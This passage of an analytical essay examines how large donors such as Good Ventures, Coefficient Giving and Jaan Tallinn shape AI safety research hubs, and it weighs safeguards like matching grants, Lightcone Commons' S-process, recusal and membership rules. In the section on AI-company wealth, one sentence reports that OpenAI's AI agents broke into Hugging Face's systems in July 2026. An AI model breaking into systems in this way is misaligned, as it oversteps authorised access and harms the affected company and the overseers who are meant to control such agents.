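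Muehlhauser returned to the subject in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), where he tried to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's team on catastrophic risks funded and why. He wrote that the organization had limited money, staff and knowledge and, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw. A rejected applicant therefore could not infer the reason from the rejection alone.

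Some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticized AI companies, so Muehlhauser posted examples that a colleague had collected. A reader noticed that the list included journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser acknowledged the mistake. The remaining examples are good evidence against a general ban on such criticism, but they cannot show how many other people kept quiet. Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, meaning that its examples were easy to find.

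Criticizing an AI company is also different from criticizing the donor. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but his "honest best guess" was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce a grantee's chances of funding. He cited no grant that anyone had lost this way.

A grantee should worry less about such a guess if Open Philanthropy can find the money elsewhere. Habryka thought Good Ventures still supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka put Good Ventures' grants through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year, and Open Philanthropy later reported over $100 million from other donors in 2024. On those figures, Good Ventures' share was at most about 86 percent. Habryka's figure was higher partly because he did not want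 to count grants that other donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice.

### Declining to fund and changing what people say

Donors may decline to fund things they dislike, and Good Ventures did not owe Lightcone another grant. Its refusal made Lightcone poorer, but Habryka went on criticizing Moskovitz under his own name. He may have found this easier because he had already lost the money. The greater danger to independence is self-censorship by people who fear losing current or future grants.

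Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described this fear before either the office closure or Good Ventures' decision. They had criticized the study of existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021), and they reported that senior scholars had privately warned them, fearing that criticism of central figures in effective altruism could cost researchers their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Their account is first-hand evidence of the warnings, but only hearsay about how the funder would behave. Even a mistaken fear can keep people quiet, although Cremer and Kemp published anyway.

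The strength of this fear depends partly on how a donor refuses. If Good Ventures rejects a single project, the grantee can look for another donor and keep the rest of its funding. But if one unwelcome activity can cost an organization all its Good Ventures money, as Habryka described, a hub's operator has a reason to turn away a speaker or an event that has nothing to do with the grant. Unclear limits make this worse, because a cautious operator will avoid anything the funder might object to. Moskovitz knew that people wanted more detail about his decisions, but he chose to be "less legible" because he expected every explanation to give his critics something new to attack.

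## Proposed safeguards and the influence each would limit

A hub whose main donor won't explain its limits can look for other donors. Funders and operators have also tried changing how they choose grants and run hubs. Each safeguard limits only some of the four ways a funder can influence residents: grant decisions, the operator's control of access, grantmakers' presence in the building, and the selection of people who already agree.

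### More funders and matching grants

Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to have other donors and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage this. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Such a grantee can take more from Good Ventures only when others give more, so a dollar from another donor can bring in about one more from Good Ventures.

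An invented example shows what a match does to the single-funder share. A hub receives $3 million a year from its main funder and $1 million from everyone else, so the main funder's share is 75 percent. The hub then raises another $1 million from other donors. If the main funder gives the same as before, its share falls to

3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.60, or 60 percent.

If the main funder matches the new $1 million, its share falls only to

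4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.67, or 67 percent.

The match gives the hub more money, but it reduces the hub's dependence on its main funder by less than the new donations alone would have. It may still be worthwhile, because the promise of a match can persuade people to donate. A one-to-one match on new money can never bring the main funder's share below 50 percent, however much this hub raises.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, has promised to match outside donations at rates such as half, one or three times the amount given. At the three-times rate, the fund supplies three-quarters of the combined money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists greater independence for grantees as one of the program's goals. Applicants who agreed to accept matching funds got a boost in their evaluations. Matching would make a hub that lives mainly on Coefficient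 Giving's grants less dependent on that funder, but it could make an organization that already relied on Tallinn more dependent on him.

Small donors can help too. Longview, which advises donors and runs its own funds, has one fund with more than 2,000 individual donors. When choosing that fund's grants, Longview considers whether this broad support would help a project show its independence from major funders and industry. On the Manifund platform, donors entrust budgets to individuals called regrantors, who give the money away. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000, about a tenth of the $1.4 million Habryka thought Lightcone needed to stay open in 2026.

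Adding donors to a hub mainly weakens a funder's influence over grants and renewals. It also gives the hub's operator less reason to turn away the funder's critics, provided the hub could survive without that funder. Having four equal donors offers little protection if the hub would have to close after losing a quarter of its income. New donors to the hub also do not protect a resident whose own salary still comes from Coefficient Giving.

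New donors may also rely on the same advisers as existing ones. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. If several of them support a hub on its recommendation, the hub's accounts will show several funders even though the same grantmakers chose it each time. Coefficient Giving has welcomed the growth of independent advisers, including Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A hub assessing its independence should therefore count the people who recommended its grants as well as the donors who paid for them.

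Diversification also takes time away from running the hub. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, tells potential donors that grantees often have to apply to dozens of funders and rewrite the application for each. The platform has an interest in saying this, since it sells a solution, but anyone seeking several grants faces some version of the problem. It is harder on independent researchers, who have to stop doing research to write applications, than on large hubs, which can hire someone to raise money.

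### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

The S-process lets several funders consider the same applications and share the cost of grants. Habryka helped develop it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in July 2026 he launched Lightcone Commons to offer it to more donors.

Evaluators rank the projects they would fund and decide how much each should receive before additional money would do more good elsewhere. Funders likewise rank the evaluators, or choose projects directly. Software then shows each funder which grants their next million dollars would pay for. In a conversation with Austin Chen, who had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Habryka stressed that funders decide last and can withdraw if they dislike the result. Deciding last also lets them check whether an evaluator ranked a good project low in the hope that others would pay for it.

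Funders who want the same grant split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. In an invented round, one funder gives $12 million, another gives $4 million, and both want a hub to receive $400,000. The larger funder pays

$400,000 × 12 ÷ (12 + 4) = $300,000,

and the smaller pays $100,000. The larger funder still supplies 75 percent of the grant, the same as its share of the round.

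The method protects the hub more when the funders disagree. If the larger funder wants the hub to receive only $200,000 in total, it pays $150,000 of that and the smaller funder pays $50,000. The smaller funder can then add the remaining $200,000, so the hub receives the full $400,000, with 37.5 percent from the larger funder. If the larger funder wants to give nothing, the smaller one can still pay for everything, because Lightcone Commons gives no funder a veto over another's grants. A hub that offends one funder can therefore still get money from another that likes it enough and has the funds.

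Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hoped for similar amounts every three months. His tentative July list included $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Including smaller donors, the list totaled roughly $24.3 million, with 41 percent from Tallinn and 21 percent from Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November 2026. The final shares may differ from the July list because funders could change their amounts or withdraw until the end.

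Through Lightcone Commons, Moskovitz's money can reach a hub without a recommendation from Coefficient Giving. But he keeps full control over where it goes, so the platform doesn't protect applicants from his preferences. The platform can also make a hub's funding look more diverse than it is. A commenter on the announcement said it would be strange to count Moskovitz's gifts through the platform as outside money that matches a grant from Coefficient Giving.

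The people who run the process also have influence. Habryka told Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had become cautious and had adopted rules with a chilling effect, including a permanent ban on grantees who appeared to advocate violence, even through a fictional character's joke. He also complained that it had suddenly stopped making fast early grants to advocacy organizations, which by his rough estimate delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. Habryka was planning a competing platform, so he had a reason to emphasize the fund's faults. Still, if he described the rules correctly, a process with many evaluators can discourage certain speech as effectively as a single donor can.

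Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend any project, but it still leaves Habryka with considerable power. He selects every evaluator except those funders bring with them, and he is an evaluator himself. His staff give applications initial star ratings before the evaluators read them. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, where research programs rent space. A researcher there who criticizes Lightcone may be criticizing both their program's landlord and the organizer of a future grant round. An operator of another hub may have to apply for money on a competitor's platform.

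Fees also create dependence on large funders. Lightcone normally charges funders 3 percent of what they give, and each evaluator receives 2 percent of the money given on their recommendation. At those rates, $5 million from Moskovitz would earn Lightcone $150,000, and an evaluator who directed all of it would earn $100,000. Lightcone charges less for large amounts, but an evaluator still has a financial reason to make recommendations that large funders will like.

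Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the first round's evaluators, described another risk in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). He worried that the role could damage evaluators' judgment and the quality of the information they get from people around them. He had become less concerned after taking part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times without this happening to him. A hub where grantmakers eat lunch with applicants has a similar problem, but here the evaluators are writers and researchers whom residents might know as colleagues.

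According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see an application by default, as can direct grantors, who can make quick grants without waiting for the round. This saves applicants work and may bring them an unexpected supporter. But a researcher proposing a critical study of a participating funder would, by default, show that funder the plan.

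The S-process mainly limits one funder's control over grants. It can reduce the selection of like-minded people if evaluators' views differ, but it does not protect residents from a hub's operator. Evaluators also have limited time. Mowshowitz reported that the latest Survival and Flourishing Fund round had more than 200 applications even after filtering, and that he often spent far more than the expected 30 hours. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know well, which makes the work manageable but could leave an unusual project without a careful reader.

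### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and made many small grants, including some to individuals. In 2026 its managers decided to step back and close it. They had other work they considered more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that hosted the fund. One manager had begun to let those risks shape which grants to consider. No large donor was involved, but the effect on the choice of projects was similar to that of a large donor's influence.

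The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round. They planned to use the rest to start a Transformative AI Fund under a new leader, Lowe Lundin. Lightcone agreed not to charge fees on the transferred money. If the roughly $2 million the old fund expected to put into the round was the full three-quarters, the new fund would start with less than $700,000 from the old one.

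The new fund takes applications at any time and can give small grants to individuals and young organizations, so an independent researcher without connections still has somewhere to apply. Its scope is narrower than that of the old fund, which could also support work on other long-term risks, and it will need to raise more money. Researchers can also apply through Lightcone Commons. The old fund transferred nearly all of its applications there where it had permission.

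Lundin's fund has new decision-makers, while some of the old managers continue through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, so applicants have more sources of judgment than if one fund had simply replaced another. But Lightcone Commons and the ARM Fund overlap. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, runs the ARM Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, to which the ARM Fund planned to contribute about $2 million. An applicant who has failed to convince Parikh may therefore have closer to two independent alternatives than three.

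Waiting for funding is another problem for individuals. Applications for the first Lightcone Commons round closed two months before the planned decisions, and someone who missed the deadline faced a wait of up to five months. Habryka expected the average wait to fall to about two months after that round, and direct grantors can pay sooner. A researcher with no salary may still have to accept the first offer, even if a more independent funder would have made one later.

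### Changes inside a hub

Finding new donors does not determine who can remove a resident from the building. At Constellation, Redwood had that power until the two separated in 2023. Constellation, now a separate nonprofit, has it today.

The separation limits Redwood's influence over access, but it does not make Constellation financially independent of Open Philanthropy, the funder they shared. Open Philanthropy recommended its largest known grants to Constellation afterward. Constellation describes its research center as independent, which fits its legal status but gives little indication of how easily it could replace its largest donor.

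Another kind of hub combines the roles that Constellation and Redwood separated. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to AI-focused projects whose members will participate actively in person. Applicants don't have to request all three forms of support. The program gives researchers an alternative to the Berkeley hubs, but someone who accepts all three could lose them after a single dispute with the institute.

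Omega recommended complaint channels. The other measures below, and details of how each might work, are the author's inferences from the four ways of influence, not descriptions of any hub's policy.

**Confidential complaints.** A resident should be able to report pressure to someone who does not work for the operator or its main funder. That person could investigate, recommend a remedy and publish the number of complaints each year without naming anyone. Complaints could reveal an operator's misuse of access or a grantmaker's threat. They would work less well against self-censorship, because a resident who has never been threatened may have nothing definite to report. At a small hub, the details of a complaint can also identify the resident who made it.

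**Recusal** means that a grantmaker with a close personal or professional tie to an applicant leaves the decision to a colleague. It would have applied to the relationships between Redwood's leaders and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. A useful rule would specify which ties count and whether the grantmaker may still offer a private opinion, which can influence the decision as much as a vote. In a small field, recusal may exclude the person who understands the project best. One compromise is to let that person submit factual information that the applicant can read and correct.

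**Written membership rules** would limit influence through access. They could state how an operator chooses residents, how long a place lasts, what can end it, and who hears an appeal. They should also explicitly protect criticism of funders and require the operator to give written reasons for removing someone. A notice period matters too. Even the two months that Lightcone gave its residents may be too short for someone who needs both a desk and a new grant.

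Rules of this kind would not prevent much of the selection of like-minded people. An operator could follow a published rule and still interpret "promising research" as research its funder already likes. Publishing how many applicants it accepts from different research areas would make a pattern easier to see, but would not show why some people never apply.

**Seating grantmakers elsewhere** would mean residents no longer ate lunch with people who might assess their next proposal. It would also make access to grantmakers more equal, since researchers outside the hub cannot explain their work to them as casually. But residents would lose informal feedback that can stop a bad project before anyone writes an application, and grantmakers would lose chances to notice good work by people who write weak applications.

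Habryka told Chen that people who only make grants suffer from not getting to experience things themselves. He prefers people who combine grantmaking with other work, and the Long-Term Future Fund chose its managers on the same basis. Strictly separating grantmakers from researchers would worsen the problem he describes, but his solution puts more part-time grantmakers among the people they judge. Regular visits to a hub, with appointments open to anyone, would preserve some contact without making the hub the grantmakers' everyday office.

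**Longer, unrestricted grants** would mean that a hub has to please its funder less often. A three-year grant gives an operator more freedom in the first year than in the last, when renewal approaches. Longer grants also make a funder's mistakes more expensive, because the funder keeps paying after losing confidence in the work. A year of savings could benefit a hub in much the same way, and would give residents time to find another office if no new donor appeared.

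### Money from AI companies' founders and staff

The largest change in funding may come from people who became rich through AI companies. Smith (2026) interviewed Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, about this prospect in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that stock listings by Anthropic, which has since gone public, and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donors who spent 10 percent of that each year would give away about $37 billion annually, which Berger rounded to around $40 billion. These estimates cover all causes, and AI safety would receive only part of the money.

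Even a small fraction could greatly reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, but it might not reduce Coefficient Giving's influence. Smith reported that Anthropic executives favor the organization and expected it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new giving, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Berger said he had basically no idea how much Coefficient Giving would eventually handle. If many Anthropic employees follow its recommendations, a hub could replace most of its Good Ventures money and still need the same grantmakers' approval.

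Berger defended philanthropy's role by pointing to Redwood, one of two organizations OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He said such infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. He argued that governments move more slowly and have struggled to keep staff at their own AI safety institutes, and said of companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Philanthropy could train experts whom regulators might later hire.

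This is a good argument for donors paying for such work before governments will. TNW reported that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, so the funding had already produced people able to investigate a major incident. But the argument does not show that one organization should direct most of the money, and it is weaker when the donors' wealth comes from the companies under investigation.

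Berger rejected the idea that his organization was becoming "the Anthropic Foundation" and said it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The organization can keep its distance more easily while Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. A grantmaker who relies on Anthropic shareholders could hesitate to recommend a project that might embarrass the company, even if no shareholder has asked for caution.

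Having many employee donors would offer a hub some protection, since it could offend one without losing the others. But if they worked at the same company, their wealth would still depend on the same stock. In a hypothetical case, a hub receives 40 percent of its income from Good Ventures and 2 percent from each of 30 employees of one AI company. Its largest single-funder share is only 40 percent, but the other 60 percent of its income depends on the value of one company's stock.

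TNW argued that this would make outside scrutiny of AI companies depend on their stock market value, so budgets could shrink just when the case for scrutiny became stronger. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft relayed an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their money in AI, in which case these older donors would not be a reliable reserve. Another commenter thought the loss might matter less because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

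A hub could adopt a limit modeled on FAR.AI's 10 percent cap on revenue from for-profit AI developers. By extension, it could count gifts from a company's founders, employees and affiliated foundation toward the limit, and disclose any donor with a large financial interest in a company its residents study. The limit would keep the hub from depending on a single AI company, but the hub would also have to refuse some of the money most likely to replace Good Ventures' funding.
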